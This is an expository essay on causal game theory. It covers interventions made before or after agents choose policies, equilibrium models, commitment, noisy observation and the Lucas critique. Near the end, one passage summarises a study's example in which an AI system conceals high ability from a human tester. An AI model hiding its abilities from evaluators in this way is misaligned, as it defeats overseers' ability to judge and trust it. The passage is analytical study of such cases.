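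A *collider* (A → B ← C), by contrast, blocks the path unless we know the middle variable or something it influences. For example, a car won't start if the battery is dead or the tank is empty, and these two faults are independent. But if we know that the car won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a dead battery more likely.

If the variables we know block every path between A and C, they *d-separate* A from C. A and C are then independent given what we know, whatever the model's parameters are. If some path stays open, A and C are dependent given what we know for at least some choice of parameters.

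To apply this to games, Hammond and colleagues start with the mechanised graph and remove the arrows between mechanisms, so that each mechanism points only to its own variable. If agents play best responses, a mechanism is relevant to the rule for a decision D exactly when it passes at least one of two tests:

- **Payoff test:** the mechanism is not d-separated from the agent's payoffs that D can influence, given D and everything the agent observes at D.
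- **Observation test:** the mechanism is not d-separated from what the agent observes at D, given nothing.

The payoff test is intuitive because the best action in a situation depends on the expected payoff of each action there. The observation test is also needed because a best response maximises the agent's average payoff over all situations. A situation with probability zero adds nothing to that average, so the agent's rule can prescribe any action there. This is why the firm could treat graduates in any way when nobody went to university. If a change makes the situation possible, the agent's choice there starts to affect the average.

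Koller and Milch's earlier criterion uses only the payoff test. That is appropriate if we assume agents would choose well in every situation, including those that never arise.

### Relevance in the job market

For the job market, the tests give these results:

| Mechanism | Relevant to the worker's rule? | Relevant to the firm's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hard-working | Yes, by the observation test only | Yes |
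| Worker's payoffs | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoffs | No | Yes |
| Worker's rule | — | Yes |
| Firm's rule | Yes | — |

The worker's payoffs are irrelevant to the firm's rule because every path from the mechanism for those payoffs goes through the worker's payoff, which is a collider. The firm observes neither this payoff nor anything it influences, so these paths are blocked.

The worker's rule is relevant to the firm because of this path:

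worker's rule → attendance ← temperament → firm's payoff

Attendance is a collider here, but the path is open because the firm sees whether the applicant has a degree. So the firm can't tell what a degree implies about temperament unless it knows which workers choose to get one.

The worker already knows their own temperament, so their best responses to a given rule from the firm don't depend on the chance of being hard-working, as long as that chance is above 0 and below 1. At the extremes it does matter. If all workers are hard-working, for example, the worker's plan for what to do if lazy has no effect on the expected payoff, so any such plan is equally good.

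The worker's payoffs have no arrow to the firm's rule, but changing them can still affect the firm's rule through the worker's rule. Suppose the cost of university for lazy workers rises from 2 to 6. A job is worth only 5, so lazy workers never attend. There is now an equilibrium in which all hard workers attend, no lazy ones do, and the firm hires only graduates. This equilibrium was impossible when the cost was 2, because lazy workers would have attended too. The firm earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 per applicant in this equilibrium, compared with 0.5 before.

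### When timing makes no difference

Suppose we give a variable a new distribution, either before the agents choose their policies or afterwards. Both calculations use the new distribution, so their answers can differ only if the policies differ.

The two calculations give the same answer for an outcome if none of the decision rules that could respond to the change influence that outcome. To find these rules, we start at the changed mechanism and follow the arrows between mechanisms forward. Agents choose any rule we don't reach as they did before, because nothing it responds to has changed.

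Suppose the firm gives every applicant a test that reveals their temperament. It then hires hard workers and rejects lazy ones, whether or not they have a degree. If we assume that the firm chooses well in every situation, the worker's rule is no longer relevant to the firm's rule, so nothing connects the cost of university to the firm's rule. A university subsidy then doesn't change whom the firm hires, even if the firm knows about it. Introducing the test changes the graph, so we have to work out again which rules are relevant to which. Mishra and colleagues require this after any intervention that fixes, adds or removes an object-level variable.

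This argument also requires that the agents whose rules we reach still have some rational choice. If the change leaves that part of the game without an equilibrium, the whole game has none. The set of pre-policy answers is then empty, even for outcomes that those agents don't influence.

The two calculations can also agree when the change reaches a relevant rule, because the rational choices may stay the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −4. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

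Now suppose the payoff for mutual defection drops to −3 each. The payoffs are relevant to both players' rules, so we can't rule out a response from the graph alone. But defecting is still better against a cooperator, since 0 is more than −1, and against a defector, since −3 is more than −4. Both players defect and get −3 whether or not they know about the change.

If the payoff for mutual defection falls to −5, the two calculations give different answers. Players who don't know about the change keep defecting and get −5 each. If they do know, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player defects and gets 0 while the other cooperates and gets −4. In the third, each player defects with probability one half and has an expected payoff of −2.5. Each player originally got −2, so the change lowers each player's payoff by 3 if it is secret, but by only 0.5 on average if it is known and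 they both randomise.

The two answers agree as long as the policies match in the situations that arise after the change, even if they differ elsewhere. For example, when the firm was already hiring all graduates, compulsory university gave the worker 3.5 whether it was imposed openly or in secret. The firm's rule for non-graduates made no difference, because there were none left.

However, people may move to a different equilibrium even when the set of equilibria stays the same. The two people meeting in a corridor have a third equilibrium besides keeping left and keeping right, in which both toss a coin. Suppose they do this and each loses 1 if they collide, so each loses 0.5 on average. Then a café opens nearby, people start carrying hot coffee, and the loss from a collision rises to 2 each. The three equilibria are the same as before. If the pair keep tossing coins, their average loss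 rises to 1 each. If they know about the coffee, they may settle on keeping right to avoid the danger, and then they lose nothing.

Both calculations give the same set of possible losses here, 0 and 1, but the actual loss may depend on whether people know of the change. To conclude that timing doesn't matter, we also have to assume that people stay in the same equilibrium. *Equilibrium Causal Games* limits its results to games it calls "selection-stable", and treats a change in how players select an equilibrium as a separate intervention. A "keep right" sign in the corridor would be such an intervention, since it affects which side people choose without changing any payoff.

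### Does timing matter with only one agent?

In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues limit their remark about single agents to those with *sufficient recall*. An agent has sufficient recall if its own decision rules don't depend on one another in a loop, as judged by the payoff test. This is always true of an agent with only one decision, so the umbrella example is a counterexample to the remark even with this condition.

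The condition doesn't help because it concerns only arrows between the agent's decision rules. In the umbrella example, the arrow that matters runs from the chance of rain to the single decision rule.

The relevance tests show where the remark holds. The table below assumes the agent chooses well in every situation, so only the payoff test applies.

| What changes | Does timing make a difference? | Example |
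|---|---|---|
| The agent's only decision | No | A neighbour hands over an umbrella |
| An earlier decision that the agent remembers, along with what it knew then | No | Someone enrols a student on a course |
| A later decision | It can | Someone blocks the student's job application |
| How often an observed event with no hidden causes occurs | No | Dark mornings become more common |
| How reliable an observation is | It can | Weather forecasts get worse |
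| An unobserved event that affects the payoff | It can | More rain falls under the same sky |
| A payoff that the decision can't influence | No | The government pays everyone a flat grant |
| A payoff that the decision can influence | It can | Lighter umbrellas come on the market |

A person who carries an umbrella only under dark clouds gains nothing from advance warning that dark mornings will become more common, because that rule makes sense however common the clouds are. The person also sees a forecast before deciding, but if forecasts become less accurate, the best response to a given forecast may change, so advance warning may help. In the graph, the forecast is a collider between its own mechanism and the actual weather, and observing it opens the path between them.

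The two rows about decisions differ because people plan ahead. Suppose a student can pay in spring for a course that is useful only if they apply for a certain job in autumn. If someone enrols the student on the course, the student's rule for autumn already covers having taken it, so advance warning would change nothing. But if someone is going to block the application, a student who knows this in spring won't pay for the course.

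With any number of agents, the timing of an intervention can affect the answer whenever the changed mechanism is relevant to a rule that an agent is still free to choose.

### Fixing a system before or after it settles

A similar problem arises in physical systems, which have no agents to inform. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, compares two orders of operation. We can fix a variable and let the system settle into equilibrium, or we can let the system settle and then fix the variable in the resulting model. Dash asks whether the two always lead to the same model:

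Equilibrate(Do(model)) = Do(Equilibrate(model))

A pre-policy calculation corresponds to the left-hand side, where the change comes first. A post-policy calculation corresponds to the right-hand side.

Dash's main example is a gas in a cylinder, under a piston with a weight on top. In suitable units, the weight is 10 and the temperature is 50. The piston comes to rest when the gas pressure balances the weight, so the pressure is 10. The piston's height is the temperature divided by the pressure, or 5. In the causal model of the settled system, the weight determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the height.

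Now suppose pins through the cylinder wall hold the piston at a height of 5, and we then double the weight. If we fix the height in the settled model, the weight still determines the pressure, so the model predicts a pressure of 20. In reality, the pins carry the extra weight. The gas has the same volume and temperature as before, so its pressure is still 10.

Fixing the upward force on the piston causes a worse error. In the settled model, a larger force goes with a higher pressure and therefore a lower piston. Someone who wanted to lower the piston might conclude that they should push it up harder. If they did, the piston would accelerate out of the cylinder, and the system would have no equilibrium.

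Dash repeated the argument in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005). The argument matters for research because scientists often build causal models from data on systems that have already settled. *Learning Causal Models That Make Correct Manipulation Predictions With Time Series Data* (Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel, 2010) concludes that most existing programs for finding causal structure in data are unreliable for predicting the effects of manipulations.

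The settled model gives the wrong answer for the pins because fixing the height in it removes the wrong equation. We drop the gas law, which relates height to pressure and temperature, and keep the requirement that pressure balance the weight. When pins fix the height, the gas law still holds, but the pressure no longer has to balance the weight.

Later work avoids the problem by keeping track of the equations. In *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020), an intervention can target an equation instead of a variable. The paper proves that replacing an equation with another in the same variables gives the same result whether it is done before or after working out the causal order. One example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the water level is steady, the outflow equals the inflow. If gravity became stronger, the outflow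 and the pressure at the drain would return to their original values, and only the water level would be lower.

Another solution is to keep each equation attached to the variable whose movement it described, even after the system settles. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) does this for a class of systems that evolve in steps. In those systems, fixing a variable before or after the system settles gives the same answer. The disadvantage is that the graph is less informative. For the bathtub, it shows the water level as a cause of itself and no longer shows most of the independences between variables.

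The philosopher Naftali Weinberger rejects Dash's conclusion. In *Intervening and Letting Go* (2021), he argues that some equilibrium systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when we fix a certain variable and one for when we let it vary. He sees no basis for preferring either, even though the model that lets the variable vary wrongly predicts what happens when we fix it.

It is right to keep both models for games because each describes something that can happen. A firm that hasn't heard about a change can keep using its old rule, and the post-policy calculation is then correct. The pressure in the cylinder, by contrast, adjusts to the pins automatically. But in games, as with the piston, using the wrong model can give a wrong prediction.

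*Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) applies Dash's warning to markets. It discusses a study that used a causal graph of the Bing search engine, with variables such as search queries, advertisers' bids and prices, to predict how changes to the algorithm that scores advertisements would affect revenue. Such a prediction may fail if the market is in equilibrium, because the arrows in the graph can change direction when someone intervenes.

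### Choosing which variables can respond

*Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) developed a framework for such problems in economics. Each variable has a *response*, the value it takes when it is free to react to the others, and a *setting*, a value that someone imposes on it. The analyst divides the variables into blocks. The variables in a block respond together while those outside it stay at their settings.

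One example is a program that predicts Y from X as α + βX, choosing the weights α and β to minimize the average squared error. Suppose X has an average of 2, Y has an average of 5, and the best slope is 1. The program then chooses β = 1 and α = 5 − 1 × 2 = 3. If the best slope rises to 2 and the averages stay the same, the program changes to β = 2 and α = 1. But if someone has *clamped* β at 1, the best α is still 3. The steeper slope therefore changes α only if the program can also change β.

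If someone had clamped β at 2, the program would still have chosen α = 1, as it did when both weights were free. White and Chalak show that, in their example, clamping one weight at the value it would have taken anyway never affects the other. Likewise, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the milder change, holding the players to their old policies makes no difference if they would have chosen those policies again.

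In a game, a block can contain a single player, who plays a best response to the fixed strategies of the others. If all the players are in one block, they respond jointly, and the result is an equilibrium. A post-policy intervention leaves every player's policy unchanged. When several responses are equally good, White and Chalak use a further principle to choose one, such as taking the simplest to compute, so they get a single answer whereas Hammond and colleagues would report a set of answers.

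*Equilibrium Causal Games* gives the analyst less choice, because all its interventions require solving for the equilibrium again. The players' policies therefore don't stay fixed by default. An intervention can set a variable, change the payoffs, change who is playing, or change how the players select an equilibrium.

Two competing firms show how much this can matter. Suppose they sell the same product at a price equal to some constant minus their total output. For every extra unit that one firm produces, the other's best output falls by half a unit. Now let the first firm receive a tax refund of 2 for each unit it makes. If its rival's output stayed the same, it would produce 1 more unit. But the rival cuts back, which leads the first firm to expand further, and so on. The first firm's total increase is

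1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 4/3

and the rival produces 2/3 less. If neither firm knows about the refund when it chooses its output, neither output changes.

In this example, the firms would reach the new equilibrium by responding to each other in turn, because each response is smaller than the one before. The framework also accepts equilibria that firms adjusting this way would move away from, so the new solution shows which choices would be consistent with each other, but not whether the firms would arrive at them. To model a refund that neither firm knows about, the analyst has to fix both outputs at their old levels as part of the intervention.

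## What happens when only some agents know of the change?

The calculations so far have assumed that either every agent with a choice left can respond to a change or none can. But often only some agents learn of a change. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a worker who has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about.

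An intervention is *visible* to an agent if the agent can adapt its policy to it, and each agent has its own set of visible interventions. The change is fully pre-policy if every agent's set contains all the interventions, and fully post-policy if every set is empty. Cases in between require a new method of calculation.

### Four basic changes

Mishra and colleagues build all interventions from four *primitive* ones:

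- Fix an object-level variable, as when a neighbour hands over an umbrella.
- Fix a mechanism variable, as when the climate becomes wetter.
- Add an object-level variable, as when a newspaper starts to print a weather forecast.
- Remove an object-level variable, as when the newspaper drops the forecast.

These four primitives are enough to turn any game into any other. The proof adds all the variables of the new game, removes all those of the old one, and attaches the new rationality relations, though fewer steps are usually enough. Each primitive can also be undone, which the method relies on later.

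The list describes what changes but not who knows about it. Hammond and colleagues link the two, because agents in their framework can respond only to changes in mechanism variables. Mishra and colleagues let any group of agents see a change at either level. In one of their examples, the job market moves to "EffortVille", where every worker is hard-working. We can model this by setting the chance of being hard-working to 100% or by setting the worker's temperament directly, and we can let everyone know in either case.

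The effect of making all workers hard-working depends on who knows about it. Suppose hard workers were attending university with probability 0.5, and the firm was hiring all graduates and 80% of non-graduates. If nobody knows of the change, half of the workers attend, and the chance of getting a job is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The firm earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 per applicant. If the firm knows, it hires everyone and earns 3 per applicant, whether or not the workers also know. If only the workers know, they have no reason to change their behaviour, because a hard worker does equally well with or without a degree. The firm still rejects 20% of non-graduates.

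Hiding a change from the firm is different from hiding a degree from it. A firm that hasn't heard about EffortVille still sees every degree but misjudges what it implies, whereas a firm that can't see degrees knows less about each applicant but can choose a sensible rule for that situation.

### Solving the game in stages

To calculate the effect of a partly visible change, we put the primitive interventions into an ordered list of sets. For every agent, there must be a point in the list where the interventions applied so far produce exactly the game that agent sees. Mishra and colleagues' decomposition theorem guarantees that such a list exists, whatever each agent knows.

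The list is easy to write if one agent knows everything that another does and more, because we can apply the shared changes first and the rest afterwards. But if the worker knows only about a subsidy and the firm knows only about a quota, we apply the subsidy, let the worker choose, undo the subsidy, apply the quota, and let the firm choose. We then have to restore the subsidy so that the outcome reflects both changes. The proof's construction omits this last step because the theorem concerns only what the agents see.

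The algorithm then works through the list:

1. Apply the next set of interventions.
2. Find the rational outcomes of the game as it now stands, and pick one at random.
3. Freeze the policies of the agents who will learn nothing more.
4. Repeat until no interventions are left, then calculate the result.

Agents still free in a later round respond to the others' frozen policies. The two earlier recipes are special cases in which the first set contains either every intervention (a fully pre-policy change) or none (a fully post-policy change).

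Mishra and colleagues' pseudocode puts the first step after the third. Run in that order, it would freeze agents before they could respond to the changes they are supposed to see. The order above is the one that fits their theorem and their discussion of commitment.

### Commitment

Sometimes an agent benefits from tying its own hands, provided that others know. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a game from Letchford and Conitzer (2010), which has a leader and a follower. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

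| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top gives the leader 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does. A follower who expects Top plays Left, so without commitment the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower knows it, the follower plays Right. The leader then gets 3 and the follower gets 2, so both gain from this commitment even though the leader gives up its better action.

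In a causal game, the commitment is an intervention that sets the leader's decision rule to "always Bottom" and is visible to the follower. If the same intervention is hidden from the follower, the follower still plays Left and the leader gets 1. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but that is the payoff for Top. The correct figure agrees with the general rule that secretly overriding an agent's decision can't raise that agent's payoff.

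Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, sets two conditions for this kind of commitment, known as Stackelberg commitment. The leader must be unable to go back on it, and the follower must see it before moving. A statement of intent fails the first condition. If the follower believed the leader's promise to play Bottom and chose Right, the leader would do better by breaking the promise, for a payoff of 4, so the follower has no reason to believe it. Modeling the commitment as an intervention avoids this problem by assuming that the leader can't undo it.

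The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. Suppose it commits to playing Top with probability *p*. The follower gets *p* on average from Left and 2(1 − *p*) from Right, so it plays Right as long as *p* is below two thirds. The leader's payoff is then

4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*

The leader's payoff is 3.5 at *p* = 1/2 and approaches 3.67 as *p* approaches two thirds. At exactly two thirds the follower is indifferent, and if it chose Left the leader would get only 1.67, so a cautious leader would choose a slightly smaller *p*. The follower gets about 0.67 from the leader's best mixture, compared with 1 without commitment.

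| Leader's decision rule | Leader's payoff if the follower knows the rule | Leader's payoff if the follower doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Always Top | 2 | 2 |
| Always Bottom | 3 | 1 |
| Top half the time | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Top just under two thirds of the time | Just under 3.67 | Just under 1.67 |

The mixture works only if the follower knows the leader's rule but doesn't see the action it produces. Conitzer points out that committing to a mixture differs from choosing at random which action to commit to. If the leader tosses a coin and the follower sees the result, the follower answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the leader averages 2.5 instead of 3.5. A museum that varies its night patrols at random is in the better position because a burglar who watches for a month can learn how often the guard visits each room, but not where the guard will be tonight.

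Conitzer also describes a quick way to find the best mixture. For each of the follower's actions, we take the mixtures to which that action is a best response and find the one that is best for the leader. We then pick the best of these. Here, Left is a best response if *p* is at least two thirds, and the leader gets at most 2. Right is a best response if *p* is at most two thirds, and the leader gets up to 3.67. Finding the best mixture for each action is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. No comparably fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

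Committing to a single action can leave a player worse off. A footballer who has to announce which corner a penalty will go to does worse than one who keeps quiet. Committing to a mixture of actions avoids this problem. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the possible payoffs of the player who commits to a mixture are, as a set, at least as high as in the Nash equilibria of the game without commitment. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, that player's payoff is the same with or without commitment. So a footballer who mixes corners in the best proportions neither loses nor gains if the goalkeeper knows those proportions.

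### How clearly must the follower see?

So far the follower has either known the leader's rule or known nothing about the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a case in between, where the follower sees the leader's action imperfectly, and found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the leader moves first in the game above, and the follower gets a report of the leader's action that is correct 99% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader plays Bottom, it will play Right whatever the report, because it will take a report of Top to be a mistake. But then the leader could switch to Top and get 4, so this isn't an equilibrium. If the follower is sure that the leader plays Top, it will play Left whatever the report, and Top is then the leader's best action. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises,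 and it gives the leader 2, the same as if the follower saw nothing. The leader's payoffs in Bagwell's own example are each 2 higher than in our table. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) solves that example by computer.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. There is always one of these close to the outcome with full commitment when the noise is small. In our game, the follower always plays Right after a report of Bottom, and plays Right with probability *r* after a report of Top. The leader gains 2 if the follower plays Right instead of Left, and gains 1 by playing Top instead of Bottom. It is therefore willing to randomise only if playing Bottom raises the chance of Right by exactly one half. If reports are wrong with probability ε, this means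 that

(1 − 2ε)(1 − *r*) = 1/2, so *r* = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

With 1% noise, *r* is about 0.49. The leader plays Bottom about 98% of the time, so a report of Top is wrong one time in three, just often enough to leave the follower indifferent. The leader's payoff is 3 − ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 2.99.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader nearly always plays Top and gets about 2. Turocy calculates that the high-commitment equilibrium exists in Bagwell's example as long as reports are at least 75% accurate. The same threshold applies in our game, since *r* reaches zero at ε = 1/4. The leader's payoff in the high-commitment equilibrium falls gradually from 3 to 2.5 as accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Below 75%, the leader's payoff drops abruptly to 2.

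*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a weaker conclusion for games with more than two players. Unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, a game with slight noise still has an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes that would be credible without noise, though not necessarily the one the leader wants.

Bagwell's result matters less for interventions than for actions that a leader freely chooses. A follower who has inspected the machine that moves for the leader, and knows that the machine always plays Bottom, doesn't need the report, so noise in the report does no harm. If an outsider instead tosses a coin to decide which action the leader has to take, the report is the follower's only evidence of that action, so the follower acts on the report. A leader who has to play Bottom then gets 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98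 on average.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the rival predictions on students in Berlin. The leaders' payoffs were those in our table, at 1.60 marks per point, and the followers' payoffs resembled those in Bagwell's example. Twenty leaders and twenty followers played at each noise level, with a new partner in each of five rounds. These are the numbers of leaders who chose the equivalent of Bottom:

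| Chance of a wrong report | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Only the first round at 10% noise looks much like Bagwell's prediction, and the leaders moved away from it as they gained experience. In an extra session of ten rounds with 10% noise, 9 of 11 leaders chose Bottom in each of the last three rounds. Oddly, leaders committed less often with no noise than with 1%. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom, since the game without noise was so simple that some students tried something else.

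The followers' behaviour is evidence against Bagwell's equilibrium, in which they ignore the reports and always play Left. After a noisy report of Bottom, they played Left in only 16 of 212 cases. Their behaviour doesn't fit van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium very well either. Under that equilibrium, followers should have played Right after a report of Top 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% with 10% noise, but they did so less than a quarter of the time. This second result is weak evidence because there were few such reports in the later rounds. Huck and Müller give a simpler explanation, which is that followers mostly took the report at face value and leaders learned that they did.

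The follower may also have to give up some payoff to see the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including models of firms that compete on quantity or price, even a small loss from looking leaves payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't look at all. A follower who can predict the action has no reason to look, and if the follower won't look, the leader has no reason to stick to that action. Randomising can again restore the commitment in our game. If looking lowers the follower's payoff by a small amount *k*, then in one equilibrium the leader plays Bottom with probability 1 − *k*, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays Right without looking. The leader gets 3 from either action.

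### What Alice thinks Bob knows

A commitment is easy to solve in stages because the leader has no choice left, so we don't have to ask what it expects the follower to know. Such expectations matter in Mishra and colleagues' other example, a Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob. The payoffs are those of the last section, except that someone who cooperates alone gets −5 instead of −4. Both players defect, for a total of −4. Now Alice, but not Bob, hears that mutual cooperation will go unpunished, so each player would get 0 for it instead of −1.

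The game that Alice sees has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Bob sees the old game and defects. If Alice is equally likely to act on either of her equilibria, the expected total is

0.5 × (−5 + 0) + 0.5 × (−2 − 2) = −4.5

Offering a reward for cooperation has thus lowered the total by 0.5. If Alice cooperates with some other probability *p*, the total is −4 − *p*, so the total depends on why she would cooperate.

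Alice has very little reason to cooperate. If Bob cooperates, she gets 0 whatever she does. If he defects, she gets −5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore a best response only if she is certain that Bob will cooperate. If the reward were bigger, so that mutual cooperation paid 1 each, she would want to cooperate whenever she thought the chance of Bob's cooperating was above three quarters. But Bob hasn't heard about the reward, so he won't cooperate.

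Mishra and colleagues describe two ways to model the example and give a total of −4.5 for both, but that total is correct only for the second. In the first, the algorithm freezes Bob's policy, then makes the change and lets Alice respond. Bob's policy is already fixed at "defect" when Alice chooses, so she defects too and the total is −4. In the second, the algorithm makes the change, freezes Alice's policy, and cancels the change before Bob chooses, so Alice is deceived.

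The order in which we freeze the policies therefore carries an assumption about what agents believe. An agent who chooses later responds to the actual policies of those who chose earlier. An agent who chooses earlier treats everyone still free as if they saw the same game. The visible sets don't determine the order, so the same account of who knows what can lead to different answers:

| Who has heard about the change? | Possible actions (Alice, Bob) | Total payoff |
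|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Defect, defect | −4 |
| Both, and each knows the other has | Cooperate, cooperate, or defect, defect | 0 or −4 |
| Only Alice, who thinks Bob has too | Cooperate, defect, or defect, defect | −5 or −4 |
| Only Alice, who knows Bob hasn't | Defect, defect | −4 |

When agents differ in what they know, the modeller should choose the order deliberately. If Alice knows that Bob does not know of the change, his policy has to come first.

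### Treating the change itself as uncertain

The standard approach in game theory avoids the problem of order. It comes from John Harsanyi, who showed in the 1960s how to turn a game in which players are unsure of the rules into one in which they are unsure of an event. We add a chance variable for whether the change happened and draw arrows from it to the decisions of the agents who find out. The other agents know only the probability of the change, *c*. All agents start from the same *c*, an assumption called a *common prior*. We then solve the enlarged game once, with each agent choosing its policy knowing which agents will find out.

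Suppose Alice sees whether the change happened and Bob doesn't, so Bob has to make the same choice in both cases. If the change hasn't happened, Alice defects, so he loses by cooperating. If it has happened, he gains nothing by cooperating, even if Alice cooperates. He therefore defects for any *c* below 1. Alice can work this out, so she defects too, and the total remains −4.

With the bigger reward, Bob's choice can depend on *c*, the probability of the change. Suppose Alice cooperates when she sees that mutual cooperation gives them 1 each, and defects otherwise. Bob gets *c* − 5(1 − *c*) on average by cooperating and −2(1 − *c*) by defecting, so he prefers to cooperate if *c* is above three quarters. In the resulting equilibrium, he responds to a change he never sees, since he considers it likely. Visible sets can't represent this, because they only specify whether Bob sees an intervention.

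The same method gives a different answer for the hidden commitment. Suppose an outsider forces the leader to play Bottom with probability *c*, and the follower can't see whether this has happened. An unforced leader plays Top. The follower gets 2*c* on average from Right and 1 − *c* from Left, so it plays Right if *c* is above one third. A leader forced to play Bottom then gets 3, the same as if the follower had seen the change, and an unforced leader gets 4. The earlier payoff of 1 applies only if *c* is below one third. The post-policy calculation is therefore reliable for changes that the other agents consider impossible or unlikely. It can fail when they suspect a change. For example, patients in a blinded trial may act on the odds that they received the drug.

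A common prior is a strong assumption because it rules out agents who are certain of incompatible things. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of a human who tests whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly. The system has high ability with probability 0.1 and low ability otherwise. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the true ability, and gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

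If the system knew all this, it would report truthfully, the human would always deploy it, and both would get 1. But the system mistakenly thinks that the human is testing for dangerous abilities, can't see the true ability, and wants to deploy only systems whose ability is low. The game it imagines has an equilibrium in which the system always reports low ability and the human deploys it whenever it does. If each side follows its equilibrium policy from its own game, a system with high ability conceals it and the human refuses to deploy it. On average, the system gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and the human gets 0.9. This pair of policies is the natural prediction, but it is not an equilibrium in either game.

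To handle such cases, Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent beliefs about the game, about the other agents' beliefs, and so on. They show that Nash equilibria exist in these games, but argue that these equilibria often prescribe implausible behaviour, because they let agents anticipate policies that make no sense in the game the agents think they are playing. Their alternative cuts off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth, finds best responses at the deepest level, and then works back up to the actual agents. If Alice knows that Bob hasn't heard the news, this method first works out Bob's choice in the old game, which is to defect, and then Alice's best response, which is also to defect.

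## Why do forecasts go wrong when they hold behaviour fixed?

Economists often forecast the effect of a new measure by estimating from past data how people behave and assuming they will keep behaving that way. This is a post-policy calculation, so the forecast can fail if people hear of the measure and revise their policies, even if the estimate fits the past perfectly. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas raised this objection to the large statistical models that governments then used, and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

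### Expected and unexpected money

Many of those models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted more inflation. A small model shows how such a conclusion can go wrong. Suppose output departs from its trend only when the money supply grows faster or slower than people expected:

output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (money growth − expected money growth)

For many years money growth has averaged 3%, with ups and downs that nobody could foresee, so people have always expected 3%. An economist who plots output against money growth finds that every year lies on the line

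output above trend (%) = 0.5 × money growth − 1.5

The central bank now considers growth of 5%, and the line predicts output 1% above trend. This prediction is correct if the bank raises growth for one year without warning, because people still expect 3% and 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1. If the bank announces 5% growth from now on and people believe it, they expect 5% and output stays on its trend. The −1.5 in the economist's line is −0.5 times the growth that people expect, so it changes to −2.5 after the announcement.

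More data from the old period wouldn't help, because the line already fits that period exactly. The data show how people act under one decision rule, and the announcement changes a mechanism that rule responds to.

Lucas derives a similar equation from the problem that suppliers face when prices rise. Each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. A higher price is worth extra production if demand for the supplier's own product has gone up, and not if all prices have. The supplier's best guess attributes a fraction θ of any unexpected rise to its own market:

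θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is one half, and a supplier that produces 1% more for each 1% rise in its relative price produces 0.5% more for each 1% of surprise inflation. If the central bank becomes more erratic and σ² triples, θ falls to one quarter, and a surprise of 2 points raises output by 0.5% instead of 1%. A measure can therefore change the slope of the line as well as its height.

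To test whether inflation could raise output permanently, economists had added up the estimated effects of current and past inflation on output. Lucas shows why this test fails. Suppose 60% of each year's inflation carries over into the next. People know this, so only the remainder surprises them and affects output. A regression then gives an effect of 0.5 for this year's inflation and −0.3 for last year's. The sum is 0.2, which seems to imply that 2 more points of inflation would keep output 0.4% higher permanently. But in the model, the permanent effect is zero once people know the new average inflation rate.

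Holding behaviour fixed can also make a forecast too low. Firms that expect a tax credit on equipment purchases to end soon have a reason to bring those purchases forward. Lucas considers a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one. When it comes on, it raises the amount of equipment firms want about 4.5 times as much as a credit they believe to be permanent would. He assumes firms adjust fully within a year, and expects the ratio to be somewhat smaller if they take longer.

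Lucas thought the models were good at forecasting the next few months, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. If a model's predictions had been too high for a while, forecasters lowered one of its constants. Such corrections help after behaviour has shifted, but they don't show how it will shift in response to something new.

Lucas draws a stronger conclusion about measures that follow no announced pattern. He argues that people will gradually work out what the government is doing, and that an economist can't predict when or how. Governments that want to forecast citizens' responses therefore "must take the latter into their confidence". This conclusion is too strong for a single hidden change, whose effect is easy to calculate in the small model, but it is more convincing for changes that last long enough for people to notice.

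### How large a change can go unnoticed?

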